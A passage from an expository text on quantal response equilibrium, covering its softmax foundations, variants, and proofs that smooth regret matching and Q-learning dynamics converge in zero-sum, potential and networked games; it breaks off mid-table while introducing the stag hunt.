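Let p be the probability of Top and q the probability of Left. Top earns the row player 4q − 2 and Bottom earns 2 − 2q, a difference of 6q − 4. Left earns the column player −4p and Right earns 8p − 4, a difference of 4 − 12p. In the Nash equilibrium both differences are zero, so p = 1/3 and q = 2/3.

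In the QRE at λ = 1, the differences don't have to be zero. They have to produce the probabilities that produced them:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(4 − 6q))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(12p − 4))

The first equation makes p rise with q and the second makes q fall as p rises, so there is exactly one solution, p ≈ 0.320 and q ≈ 0.541. There, Top earns 0.16 and Bottom 0.92, and the row player earns 0.68 by mixing them. Always playing Bottom would earn 0.24 more, and this difference is the row player's regret for as long as play remains at this point. The regret for Top is −0.51. Applying softmax to −0.51 and 0.24 gives Top a probability of 0.320 again, which is why smooth regret matching can stay at this point. The column player has a regret of about 0.08. Because both players' regrets are positive, this QRE is not even a coarse correlated equilibrium. Both regrets are still well below the worst case of (ln 2)/λ,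 or 0.69.

The row player earns slightly more here than in the Nash equilibrium, with an average payoff of 0.677 compared with 0.667. The column player's payoff is always −2 times the row player's, so this is a weighted zero-sum game. The column player plays Right too often, and the row player gains slightly more from this than they lose through their own mistakes.

Now raise the row player's payoff for Top–Left and leave everything else as it is.

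| Row's payoff at Top–Left | Nash: Top, Left | QRE at λ = 1: Top, Left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333, 0.667 | 0.320, 0.541 |
| 4 | 0.333, 0.500 | 0.358, 0.427 |
| 8 | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.404, 0.301 |

When the row player's payoff from Top rises, the row player's strategy in the Nash equilibrium doesn't change. That strategy has to make the column player indifferent, so it depends only on the column player's payoffs, and only the column player's strategy adjusts. In the QRE, the row player chooses Top more often, as most people would expect.

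Goeree and colleagues (2005) prove this "own-payoff effect" for a similar game and a wide class of response functions, and their argument also works here. Suppose the row player's Top–Left payoff rose but the row player did not choose Top more often. The column player would then have no reason to choose Left less often. But with Left at least as likely as before and the payoff higher, Top would be more attractive, so the row player would choose it more often, which contradicts the assumption. So p must rise, and q must fall in response.

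### From uniform play to Nash equilibrium

As λ increases from 0, the QRE of the original game moves from uniform play to the Nash equilibrium, although not in a straight line.

| λ | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.468 |
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.602 |
| 5 | 0.324 | 0.642 |
| 10 | 0.328 | 0.655 |
| ∞ | 0.333 | 0.667 |

As λ rises, the probability of Top overshoots one third and then returns, and the probability of Left at first moves away from its Nash value. A higher λ therefore doesn't always bring every probability closer to the Nash equilibrium.

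As λ goes to infinity, however, the QREs of any finite game can only approach Nash equilibria. Suppose instead that a sequence of QREs converges to a profile x that is not a Nash equilibrium. Then some player in x gives positive probability to an action b although another action a earns more. Payoffs are continuous in the strategies, so a earns at least some fixed amount g > 0 more than b at every QRE late enough in the sequence. The softmax formula makes b at most exp(−λg) times as likely as a, and this ratio goes to zero. So b has probability zero in x, which contradicts the assumption. McKelvey and Palfrey also show that in almost all games, shrinking the noise in the logit model selects one Nash equilibrium.

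A QRE with a finite λ is usually not a Nash equilibrium, so QRE is not a refinement, which selects among Nash equilibria. Some papers call it one, perhaps because of the limit above. In a prisoner's dilemma that Goeree and colleagues (2018) use, each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 12 and the other player gets 0. Defecting is always better, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. In the logit QRE at λ = 0.4, each player cooperates about 16% of the time.

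A logit QRE with a finite λ is a Nash equilibrium only if every player plays uniformly. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, and players in a Nash equilibrium use only best responses, so all of a player's actions would need to have the same expected payoff. Softmax would then make them equally likely. This happens in ordinary matching pennies, where each player chooses each action with probability 1/2 in the QRE for every λ.

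Refinements of Nash equilibrium also use mistakes, but let them vanish in the limit. Selten's perfect equilibrium keeps equilibria that are robust to small "trembles" by opponents, and in 1973 Harsanyi added random disturbances to payoffs and let them shrink to zero. In QRE the noise stays, as Goeree and colleagues (2005) emphasise, and players are less likely to make mistakes that lower their payoffs more.

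### The same equilibrium with entropy in the payoffs

QRE can also be stated without any mistakes, by changing what the players want. Suppose player i receives

vᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) + H(xᵢ)/λ

where H(xᵢ) is the entropy of the player's own mixed strategy. Softmax is the only strategy that maximises this sum, so a player's best response in the new game is exactly the softmax response in the old one. If all players best respond to each other in the new game, they form a Nash equilibrium there and a logit QRE in the original game, and the converse holds too.

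This is useful for proofs because the new game has smooth, unique best responses, and tools for Nash equilibrium apply to it. However, adding the entropies to a zero-sum game destroys the zero-sum property. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) restores it by subtracting each player's entropy bonus from the payoffs of their neighbours in the network. With two players, the row player's payoff becomes u₁ + H(x₁)/λ − H(x₂)/λ, and the column player's is the negative of this. Neither player can influence the other's entropy, so the subtraction doesn't change either player's best response.

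Doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ. If the payoffs in the asymmetric game double, its QRE at λ = 1 becomes the one in the λ = 2 row of the table above, while its Nash equilibrium stays the same.

Scaling only one player's payoffs also changes the QRE. Halving the column player's payoffs makes the game zero-sum and again doesn't change the Nash equilibrium, but it moves the QRE at λ = 1 to about 0.311 and 0.534, because it has the same effect as halving the column player's λ. Using a common λ for all players is therefore an assumption about how their payoffs compare, which isn't needed for Nash equilibrium.

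### Three reasons for a softmax response

The definition doesn't explain why anyone would choose by softmax, but economists have derived the formula from random shocks to payoffs, from the effort of controlling one's own actions, and from the effort of acquiring information. All three derivations give the same probabilities in the basic case, but each gives "bounded rationality" a different meaning.

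**Random shocks.** Give each action a an independent disturbance εₐ with the distribution

Prob(εₐ ≤ c) = exp(−exp(−λc − γ))

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, which makes the average zero. This is an extreme-value, or Gumbel, distribution, and its standard deviation is about 1.28/λ. The player chooses the action with the highest u(a) + εₐ. To see that this gives softmax, define

Tₐ = exp(−λ(u(a) + εₐ) − γ)

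Tₐ is smaller when the disturbed payoff is higher. Substituting the distribution of εₐ gives Prob(Tₐ > t) = exp(−t exp(λu(a))), so Tₐ behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random at the rate exp(λu(a)). The player picks the action whose alarm goes off first. Since the alarms are independent, the probability that a particular one goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

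The shocks can be errors in perceiving payoffs, or they can be real changes in payoffs, such as when a driver has a private reason to hurry today. If they are real, every player best responds to their true payoffs, and the choices look noisy only to an observer who doesn't know the shocks. Goeree and colleagues (2005) note that a QRE is then a Bayesian–Nash equilibrium, the standard concept for games with private information. The row player's regret of 0.24 in the example would not be a real loss, because it is calculated without the shocks. Including the shocks, the row player earns 1.30 on average by following them, and would earn only 0.92 by always choosing Bottom.

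The weak point is the assumption that shocks follow the extreme-value distribution. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, say there is no clear economic or psychological reason for this assumption, and no other distribution of independent shocks gives the logit formula in general. Normally distributed shocks, for instance, give the similar but less convenient probit model.

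**Control costs.** Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, assume that players know what they want to do but need effort to avoid mistakes when they do it. For softmax, the cost of playing a strategy x with n actions is

(ln n − H(x)) / λ

A mixed strategy x over n actions carries a penalty of (ln n − H(x))/λ, where H(x) is the entropy of x. The penalty is zero for playing uniformly at random and rises to (ln n)/λ for playing one action with certainty. Since ln n is constant, maximising payoff minus this penalty is the same as maximising payoff plus H(x)/λ.

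In the asymmetric game at λ = 1, the row player would earn 0.54 by tossing a fair coin against the column player's equilibrium strategy. Compared with the coin toss, playing Bottom with probability 0.68 earns 0.14 more and requires 0.07 in effort, while playing Bottom every time would earn 0.38 more but require 0.69 in effort. The player could avoid the remaining mistakes, but the extra effort would exceed the gain.

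The control-cost model differs from the random-shock model in how much a player gains from having more options. Suppose two actions are identical and both earn 1. A player with real random shocks can pick whichever action has the better shock and gets 1 + (ln 2)/λ on average. A player with control costs gets exactly 1, because the second copy adds nothing. Mattsson and Weibull stress this adjustment for the number of alternatives and present their model as a foundation for quantal responses in games.

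Effort need not have this particular cost. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki give conditions under which a person's random choices maximise expected utility minus some convex cost of the choice probabilities. Entropy is only one such cost, so evidence that people act as if control were costly would not by itself support softmax.

**Information costs.** In the model of Matějka and McKay, people can carry out any choice perfectly but don't know what the actions are worth. They start with prior beliefs and can investigate before choosing. The cost of investigating is proportional to the expected fall in entropy of their beliefs, which corresponds roughly to the number of yes-or-no questions they would need to ask. They are free to decide what to ask about. If a unit of information costs 1/λ, the best strategy is to choose with probabilities

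p(a) = w(a) exp(λu(a)) / Σ w(b) exp(λu(b))

where u(a) is the true payoff and w(a) is the probability of choosing a averaged over everything that the player thinks might be true. (Matějka and McKay use λ for the cost itself, so their λ is the inverse of the one here.) If the actions look the same beforehand, all the weights w are equal and the formula is ordinary softmax. If one action looks good from the start, it has a higher weight and people often choose it even when it turns out to be bad.

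The weights remove a well-known oddity of softmax, which Debreu pointed out in 1960. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between a bus and a train and takes each half of the time. If the company paints half its buses a different colour, the options become red bus, blue bus and train. Softmax gives each a probability of one third, so the commuter takes a bus two thirds of the time. A player in Matějka and McKay's model who knows that the buses are identical ignores one of the colours.

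Ordinary QRE has the same problem. If the row player in the asymmetric game has two identical copies of Top, their combined probability at λ = 1 is 0.351 instead of 0.320, and the probability of Left drops from 0.541 to 0.448. The Nash equilibrium stays the same apart from how the row player divides Top's probability between the two copies. QRE's predictions therefore depend on what the analyst counts as a separate action.

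Information costs also fit less easily with an equilibrium in a fixed game. In a QRE, players know the others' strategies, so they could work out which action is best and play it, with nothing left to investigate. Information costs make more sense when payoffs change between occasions and learning the current ones takes effort. A learner who uses smooth regret matching has already computed the average payoff of every action, so random shocks or control costs describe that player better.

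All three accounts imply that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, provided that the size of the shocks or the penalty on effort and information stays the same. But it might change with the stakes. Goeree and colleagues (2005) remark that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. If errors grow in proportion to payoffs, doubling the payoffs doesn't change the choice probabilities, and softmax with a fixed λ is the wrong model.

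### Beyond the logit form

Players can choose each action with probability proportional to its payoff raised to the power λ, a rule due to the psychologist Luce. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change these probabilities, but adding a constant does. The rule only works for positive payoffs, so smooth regret matching could not use it without changes, since some regrets are negative.

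To cover both rules, Goeree and colleagues (2005) define *regular* QRE through four properties of the response function. Every action has positive probability, the probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, an action becomes more likely when its own payoff rises, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. An equilibrium then exists by Brouwer's theorem, as before, and the properties restrict behavior even without a specific formula for the response function. In the asymmetric game, Top must be less likely than Bottom whenever q is below 2/3, and Left must be more likely than Right whenever p is below 1/3. Together with the reverse conditions, this leaves only 5/36, or about 14%, of the possible combinations of p and q, even if the two players have different response functions.

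The original definition allows more than this, because it doesn't require the shocks to have the same distribution. Suppose three actions earn 1, 2 and 3, with normally distributed shocks that have a variance of 10 for the worst action and 0.01 for the other two. The player chooses the worst action about 26% of the time, when its shock is large, and almost never chooses the middle one. (Goeree and colleagues give about half for the worst action, which would require a much larger variance, but the actions rank in the same order.) With no restrictions on the shocks, QRE can match any behaviour, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) show in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*.

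McKelvey and Palfrey extended QRE to games in which players move one after another in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). In their agent QRE, each decision point has its own agent, who responds noisily to the payoffs expected from that point on. Players therefore allow for their own later mistakes as well as those of others. Because of this noise, play reaches every part of the game with positive probability, so the theory doesn't need special assumptions about what players would believe after a move that should never happen.

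Gui and Taşkesen change what players know about the shocks. A shop that has tried several prices can learn how much its profit varies at each price, but it never sees what the other prices would have earned on the same day, so it can't know whether good days for one price are also good days for another. In their equilibrium, players optimistically assume the joint distribution of shocks that makes the average payoff of the best available option as high as possible. If players know the distribution of each shock separately, the result is again a Nash equilibrium of a game with an extra term in the payoffs. Depending on those distributions, the response is softmax or a rule that gives poor actions a probability of exactly zero.

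The generalised QRE of Shukla, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium*, starts from the extra term itself. Each player maximises

λuᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − fᵢ(xᵢ)

for some convex function fᵢ. If fᵢ is negative entropy, the result is logit QRE. Other choices include various measures of how far a strategy is from some reference strategy. Existence follows because such an equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with the modified payoffs.

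One simple choice of fᵢ is half the sum of the squared probabilities. With two actions whose payoffs differ by g, the player then chooses the better one with probability 1/2 + λg/2, up to a maximum of 1. Rosenthal proposed a linear rule like this in 1989, before McKelvey and Palfrey. Near a tie, choice probabilities are as sensitive to payoffs under this rule with λ = 0.5 as under softmax with λ = 1. The resulting equilibrium of the asymmetric game has p ≈ 0.318 and q ≈ 0.545, almost the same as the logit values of 0.320 and 0.541. The two rules differ much more when one action is clearly worse. If the gap is 2, the softmax player still chooses the worse action 12% of the time, while the player using the linear rule never does.

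In *Efficient Decentralized Learning of Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Shukla and colleagues (2026) let each player have a different function fᵢ. They give an algorithm for learning the equilibrium from noisy feedback on repeated plays, without central coordination. They bound the algorithm's error after a finite number of rounds, but only under assumptions that guarantee a single equilibrium.

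## Proofs that play reaches a quantal response equilibrium, 1999 to 2021

If play under smooth regret matching converges, its limit is a QRE. Suppose that in a two-player game the strategies xₜ and yₜ converge to x* and y*. The average of a converging sequence has the same limit, so the average payoff of player 1's action a tends to u₁(a, y*). If players compute payoffs from the actions they saw, the law of large numbers gives the same limit. Softmax is continuous, so x* is the softmax response to y*. In the same way, y* is the softmax response to x*, so the pair is a logit QRE. The argument works for any number of players because they draw their actions independently, so the frequency of each combination of actions tends to the product of the limiting probabilities of those actions.

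A Nash equilibrium that is not a QRE cannot be the limit. If the records in the asymmetric matching pennies game reach the Nash frequencies, one third Top and two thirds Left, each player's two actions earn the same against the record. Softmax then makes both players choose each action with probability one half, so the records drift away from the Nash frequencies.

None of this shows that play converges. Fudenberg and Kreps proved in 1993 that it does in two-player games with two actions each and a single equilibrium. Later proofs cover larger games, all by replacing the sequence of rounds with a differential equation.

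### A logarithmic clock

In round t + 1, average regret moves by (rₜ₊₁ − Rₜ)/(t + 1). On a clock that advances by 1/(t + 1) in that round, it moves by r − R per unit of time. After t rounds the clock shows 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, which is about ln t + 0.58, so in late rounds the update is close to the equation that Hu and colleagues use:

dR/dτ = r − R, with τ = ln t

One unit of τ takes play from round 100 to round 272, or from round 10,000 to round 27,183. The records of play follow the same law. If x̄ lists the frequencies with which player 1 has used each action and x is the strategy in use now, then

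dx̄/dτ = x − x̄

Each player's record always moves directly toward that player's current strategy. But that strategy is a response to the opponent's record, which is also moving, so the two records can keep moving in response to each other.

The equation leaves out the randomness of the players' draws. *Stochastic approximation* is the branch of probability theory used to determine when this randomness can be ignored. Benaïm and Hirsch (1999) used it in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games* to analyse players who best respond to the record of past play after a random shock to their payoffs. With extreme-value shocks, such players choose by softmax.

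Each round's change in the record has an expected part, (x − x̄)/(t + 1), and a random part that averages zero whatever has happened before. Over one unit of τ, the expected part has as strong an effect late in the game as early on. The random parts largely cancel, and they cancel more completely when the unit contains more rounds. For a player with two actions, their combined effect on the record has a standard deviation of at most 0.04 between rounds 100 and 272, and at most 0.004 between rounds 10,000 and 27,183. As the game goes on, the actual record therefore follows a solution of the equation more and more closely over any interval of τ of a given length.

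Even so, the record can fail to converge when every solution does. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, give the example of a point that moves clockwise around a circle except at one place, where it stops. Every solution ends there. When a random process gets there, a small push eventually moves it past that place and it goes around again, so it visits every part of the circle infinitely often.

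Benaïm and Hirsch's limit set theorem describes the set of points that the record keeps coming back to. With probability 1, this set is connected, solutions of the equation that start in it never leave, and no smaller part of it attracts everything nearby. If the equation has one rest point, and that point attracts all solutions and keeps those that start nearby close to it, then the set contains only that point, and the record converges to it with probability 1. The point on the circle does not meet these conditions, because solutions that start just past it first move away.

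### Two actions each: shrinking areas

When two players have two actions each, Benaïm and Hirsch's argument needs almost no information about the game. Let P and Q be the frequencies with which the players have used their first actions. Then

dP/dτ = f(Q) − P

dQ/dτ = g(P) − Q

where f and g are the softmax responses. A player's response depends on the opponent's record and not on their own, so the terms −P and −Q alone determine how areas change. Take any region of starting points and let all of them move according to the equations. Its area shrinks like exp(−2τ), or 1/t² in rounds.

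This rules out cycles, because no solution that starts inside a closed loop could cross it, so the area of the enclosed region would stay constant. Benaïm and Hirsch conclude that the record converges with probability 1 if the game has a finite or countable number of equilibria. Softmax responses are smooth enough to guarantee a finite number, so smooth regret matching converges to a QRE in every two-player game with two actions each, including the traffic game and asymmetric matching pennies.

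The argument fails in higher dimensions because a loop in three-dimensional space encloses no volume, so play can cycle even though volumes still shrink. Benaïm and Hirsch show that this can happen in a three-player version of matching pennies. Proofs for larger games instead need a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls, or always rises, until play reaches a QRE.

### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, let player 1 earn u and player 2 earn −u. The records are x̄ and ȳ. The current strategies are x, the softmax response to ȳ, and y, the softmax response to x̄. Softmax maximises expected payoff plus entropy divided by λ, so define the best values of this sum that the players can reach:

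W₁(ȳ) = max over p of [u(p, ȳ) + H(p)/λ]

W₂(x̄) = max over q of [−u(x̄, q) + H(q)/λ]

The Lyapunov function is the total of these two values minus the entropy of the records:

V = W₁(ȳ) + W₂(x̄) − H(x̄)/λ − H(ȳ)/λ

V is never negative. Player 1 could use the frequencies in their own record as a strategy, so W₁(ȳ) is at least u(x̄, ȳ) + H(x̄)/λ. Likewise, W₂(x̄) is at least −u(x̄, ȳ) + H(ȳ)/λ. Adding the two inequalities cancels the payoffs and gives V ≥ 0. V is zero only if both players' records equal their softmax responses, which makes the pair of records a QRE.

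Next, follow V over time. As ȳ moves, the maximising strategy x moves too, but a small change in x has no first-order effect on W₁ because x is at the maximum. Only the direct effect of ȳ counts, and the same goes for W₂:

dW₁/dτ = u(x, y) − u(x, ȳ)

dW₂/dτ = u(x̄, y) − u(x, y)

The sum is u(x̄, y) − u(x, ȳ). For the entropy terms, recall that entropy is a concave function, so its graph lies below every tangent. This means that as x̄ moves towards x, H(x̄) rises at a rate of at least H(x) − H(x̄), and similarly for ȳ. Putting the pieces together gives

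dV/dτ ≤ u(x̄, y) − u(x, ȳ) − [H(x) + H(y)]/λ + [H(x̄) + H(ȳ)]/λ

Since W₁(ȳ) = u(x, ȳ) + H(x)/λ and W₂(x̄) = −u(x̄, y) + H(y)/λ, the right side equals −V. So V falls at least as fast as exp(−τ). Since τ = ln t, where t is the number of rounds, this rate is 1/t.

The proof also shows that a zero-sum game has only one QRE at each λ. W₁ and W₂ are convex, because each is a maximum of linear functions, and minus the entropy is strictly convex. A strictly convex function reaches its minimum at a single point.

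This construction comes from *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* (Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2004), which proves that V falls but doesn't state a rate. Its theorem allows any strictly concave smoothing function that becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero. The 1/t rate holds for all of these functions, because the argument for it uses no property of entropy except concavity. The theorem also covers two-player games that can be made zero-sum by multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant, or by adding amounts that depend only on the opponent's action. One example is asymmetric matching pennies, where the column player earns −2 times what the row player earns, so V has to give the column player's terms half weight.

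Hofbauer and Sandholm combined the construction with stochastic approximation to prove that the record converges with probability 1. They also showed that choices produced by random shocks to payoffs maximise expected payoff plus some strictly concave function, under mild conditions on the distribution of the shocks. The proof therefore covers many kinds of random shocks, not just the extreme-value shocks that lead to softmax.

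### How fast the records settle

V measures how far the records are from the QRE. The natural unit for this is *relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖x) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/x(a))

It is zero if p and x are the same and positive otherwise. Because V is at least as curved as minus the entropy divided by λ, and its lowest value is zero,

KL(x̄‖x*) + KL(ȳ‖y*) ≤ λV

Suppose the first round of asymmetric matching pennies at λ = 1 was Top–Left. V is then 4.13, and the differential equation implies that it is at most 0.0041 after 1,000 rounds. For two actions, relative entropy is at least twice the squared difference in probability. So by round 1,000 the frequency of Top is within 0.05 of its QRE value of 0.320, and the frequency of Left is within 0.07 of its QRE value of 0.541.

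Near the QRE, play converges faster than this guarantee. Hofbauer and Hopkins find that small deviations from the QRE of a zero-sum game rotate around it as they shrink. The distance shrinks like exp(−τ), or 1/t, whatever the value of λ, so more sensitive players need no more rounds to converge from nearby. They do circle the QRE more times on the way, because the rotation is faster at higher λ. In the asymmetric game at λ = 1, the round number grows about 24-fold while the records make one full turn around the QRE, so a turn that starts in round 100 ends near round 2,400, when the distance is about 1/24 of what it was. At λ = 5, a turn that starts in round 100 ends around round 193, and each turn roughly halves the distance.

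Random draws slow convergence because they leave fluctuations in the record of play that shrink like 1/√t, more slowly than the 1/t rate in the equation. These fluctuations eventually account for most of the remaining distance to equilibrium. In the asymmetric game at λ = 1, they are about half a percentage point after 10,000 rounds.

### Potential games

Potential games have a function Φ whose changes match each player's gains from switching action. For mixed strategies, let Φ be its expected value. The proof for two players uses

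U = Φ(x̄, ȳ) + [H(x̄) + H(ȳ)]/λ

Look first at the effect of player 1's record moving towards x. The potential changes at the rate Φ(x, ȳ) − Φ(x̄, ȳ), which equals u₁(x, ȳ) − u₁(x̄, ȳ) by the definition of a potential. As before, H(x̄) rises at a rate of at least H(x) − H(x̄). Player 1 therefore contributes at least

[u₁(x, ȳ) + H(x)/λ] − [u₁(x̄, ȳ) + H(x̄)/λ]

to the rise in U. This is never negative, because the softmax response x maximises the expression in brackets, and it is zero only if x̄ = x. The same holds for player 2, so U rises until both records equal the softmax responses to each other.

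In the traffic game at λ = 2, U is 0.19 if both drivers have gone in half of the rounds so far. It is 1.06 at the QRE where one driver goes 88% of the time and the other hardly ever goes. Since U can't fall, no solution of the equation leads from the second situation to the first.

Hofbauer and Hopkins give this proof for two players, again allowing different units of payoff, and Hofbauer and Sandholm extend it to any number of players who keep a separate record for each opponent. With random draws, small pushes could keep the process going round, as in the example of the circle. Hofbauer and Sandholm rule this out by requiring the smoothing function to be smooth enough, a condition that entropy meets. The record then approaches a connected set of QREs with probability 1. If each QRE is isolated and small deviations from it grow or shrink at definite exponential rates, the record converges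 to a single QRE. A potential game can have several QREs, and the theorem does not determine in advance which one play will reach.

Unlike zero-sum games, potential games have no common speed of convergence. Suppose two players each earn 1 if their actions agree and 0 if they differ. For λ below 2, the only QRE is for both to choose each action half the time. If both records deviate from one half by a small amount d, each player's softmax response deviates in the same direction by λd/2. The record moves towards that response, so

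dd/dτ = −(1 − λ/2) d

and d shrinks like 1/t^(1 − λ/2). At λ = 1, halving the deviation takes four times as many rounds. At λ = 1.9, it takes about a million times as many. The theorem still promises convergence there, but nobody would play long enough to see it.

### The equation for day-to-day strategies

So far the variables have been the records. The same process also gives an equation for the strategies that players use from round to round. Softmax makes ln x(a) equal to λR(a) plus a constant that is the same for all actions, and the probabilities have to keep adding up to 1. So the growth rate of x(a) is λ times the change in R(a), minus the average of this quantity over the player's actions:

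(1/x(a)) dx(a)/dτ = λ[dR(a)/dτ − Σ x(b) dR(b)/dτ]

Now substitute dR/dτ = r − R. The instantaneous regrets average zero under x, which leaves λr(a), or λ times the payoff of a minus the player's expected payoff. The old regrets contribute −λ[R(a) − Σ x(b)R(b)], which equals −[ln x(a) + H(x)] by the softmax formula. For player i, with x₋ᵢ for the others' current strategies, the result is

dxᵢ(a)/dτ = xᵢ(a) { λ[uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)] − [ln xᵢ(a) + H(xᵢ)] }

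The first bracket is the *replicator equation* of evolutionary biology, in which a type's share of the population grows if the type does better than average. The second bracket pulls towards uniform play, because it makes an action's probability grow if −ln xᵢ(a) is above its average, H(xᵢ), as it is for rare actions.

The balance between the two is easiest to see for a pair of actions. Let ℓ be the logarithm of how many times likelier a is than b. Then

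dℓ/dτ = λ[u(a) − u(b)] − ℓ

If the payoffs are equal, ℓ shrinks towards zero and the actions become equally likely. Without the term −ℓ, only the replicator part remains, as under Hedge, and strategies in matching pennies keep cycling. Adding −ℓ makes them spiral inward.

Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, derived equations of this kind for Q-learning, a machine learning method in which a program learns from rewards. The program keeps an estimate Q(a) of each action's value and moves it a fraction α of the way towards each new reward. If the program chooses actions by softmax, its strategy follows a replicator equation with an added term for exploration, which means trying actions that look inferior. Tuyls and colleagues compare exploration to mutation and the pursuit of rewards to natural selection.

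Hu and colleagues point out that smooth regret matching follows the Q-learning equation with a learning rate of 1 when time is measured on a logarithmic scale. This holds only for a version of Q-learning that updates its estimates for all actions together. A program that receives only the reward of the action it chose updates its estimates for frequent actions more often than for rare ones. The continuous-time derivation assumes that the program updates its estimates many times before it changes its strategy.

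The strategy equation also closes a gap for games with three or more players. Hofbauer and Sandholm's players keep separate records for their opponents, whereas smooth regret matching uses the frequencies of combinations of actions, so their theorem does not directly apply to it. The strategy equation contains no records, only current strategies, and players draw from these independently. Take the potential plus entropy at the current strategies,

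U(x) = Φ(x) + Σ H(xᵢ)/λ

and write vᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − (ln xᵢ(a))/λ. Up to a constant that is the same for all of player i's actions, vᵢ(a) is the slope of U with respect to xᵢ(a). The strategy equation says that xᵢ(a) grows at the rate λ times the difference between vᵢ(a) and its average. Multiplying slopes by changes and adding up gives

dU/dτ = λ × the sum over players of the variance of vᵢ(a) under xᵢ

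So U rises unless vᵢ(a) is the same across each player's actions. When it is, ln xᵢ(a) equals λuᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) plus a constant, and the strategies form a QRE. The strategy equation under smooth regret matching therefore leads to QREs in potential games with any number of players.

### Zero-sum networks

Zero-sum games with more than two players are difficult in general. Play in three-player matching pennies, for example, can cycle. But play does converge if the game consists of two-player games along the edges of a network and the players' payoffs, suitably weighted, always add up to zero. Security and resource allocation problems can take this form, according to *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*. Such a game can have infinitely many Nash equilibria with different payoffs, but Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent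 Competition*, prove that it has exactly one QRE for given sensitivities, and that the Q-learning equation converges to it from every starting point at which all actions have positive probability.

Their Lyapunov function is the relative entropy between the QRE x* and the current strategies, with player i's share multiplied by the weight wᵢ that makes the game zero-sum:

D = Σ wᵢ KL(xᵢ*‖xᵢ)

On the clock of smooth regret matching, the strategy equation and the QRE condition give for each player

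d KL(xᵢ*‖xᵢ)/dτ = λ Σ (xᵢ(a) − xᵢ*(a)) [uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ*)] − KL(xᵢ*‖xᵢ) − KL(xᵢ‖xᵢ*)

where the sum runs over the player's actions. This sum could have either sign for a single player, since a player who does well may move away from the QRE for a while. But weighted and added over all players, the sums cancel. Multiplying one out gives player i's payoff when everyone plays x, plus the payoff when everyone plays x*, minus two mixed terms in which the player uses one profile and the neighbours use the other. The first two kinds of payoff have a weighted total of zero because the game is zero-sum. To see that the mixed terms also add up to zero, let everyone play halfway between x and x*. The weighted total is zero there too, and in a network game it is a quarter of the total at x, plus a quarter of the total at x*, plus a quarter of the total of the mixed terms. Only the relative entropies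 remain:

dD/dτ = −Σ wᵢ [KL(xᵢ*‖xᵢ) + KL(xᵢ‖xᵢ*)] ≤ −D

The last step works only if each edge is a two-player game, because a payoff that depended on three players' strategies at once would not split into these four parts. The players can have different sensitivities λᵢ, since dividing the weights by λᵢ makes the sums cancel in the same way.

Leonardos and colleagues say that convergence is exponentially fast, which is true on the time scale of Q-learning. A program with a constant learning rate α gives exponentially less weight to older rewards. With α = 0.1, a reward from 20 rounds ago counts about an eighth as much as the latest one, and near the QRE the distance to it halves about every seven rounds. Smooth regret matching gives all rounds equal weight, and its time scale is τ = ln t. D therefore falls at least as fast as 1/t, and near the QRE the distance halves each time the number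 of rounds doubles.

The slower rule, equal averaging, has an advantage when players respond to the actions drawn. With a constant α, the latest few draws always carry noticeable weight, so the estimates and strategies keep fluctuating. Under equal averaging, these fluctuations die out. Every solution of the equation converges to the single QRE, so by stochastic approximation the strategies also converge to it with probability 1.

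All players have to explore for the theorem to hold. In one experiment, *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* uses a chain of seven players, with a fixed player at each end. Each of the seven wants to choose the same side of a coin as the next player and the opposite side from the previous one. When the players in odd positions choose tails, those in even positions are indifferent, so there are infinitely many Nash equilibria. In 100 runs without exploration, the even players ended up with a different mixture each time. When only the first three players explored, the mixtures of players 4 and 6 still varied between runs. When all seven explored, every run ended at the same QRE. In asymmetric matching pennies, the cycling stopped even when only one of the two players explored.

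### Settled probabilities, random actions

In all of these games, day-to-day strategies and time-averaged play converge to the same point. If the strategies converge, time-averaged play does too, by the law of large numbers. In two-player games the converse also holds, because softmax is continuous.

Players keep choosing their actions at random even at the limit. In the asymmetric game at λ = 1, the row player still chooses Top in about 32% of rounds, in no pattern the column player could exploit. Benaïm and Hirsch prove for two-action games that when the records converge and the players' shocks are independent, the frequency of each pair of actions tends to the product of the two actions' separate frequencies. Top–Left therefore occurs in about 17% of rounds. Two players using the rule cannot end up alternating in step, as the players in fictitious play who always chose the same action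 as each other did. They also cannot coordinate their actions as drivers do at a traffic light.

Benaïm and Hirsch also show that if play converges to a point where every combination of actions has positive probability, each combination occurs infinitely often. Every QRE with a finite λ is such a point. At λ = 2, for example, two drivers who have settled on one going and the other stopping still crash about once in 6,000 rounds.

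## Several equilibria, cycles and chaos: the limits of convergence

The stag hunt shows how a game can have several QREs. Two hunters choose separately between Stag, which gives a high payoff only if both choose it, and Hare, which is safer.

| | Other: Stag | Other: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 10, 10 | 1, 8 |
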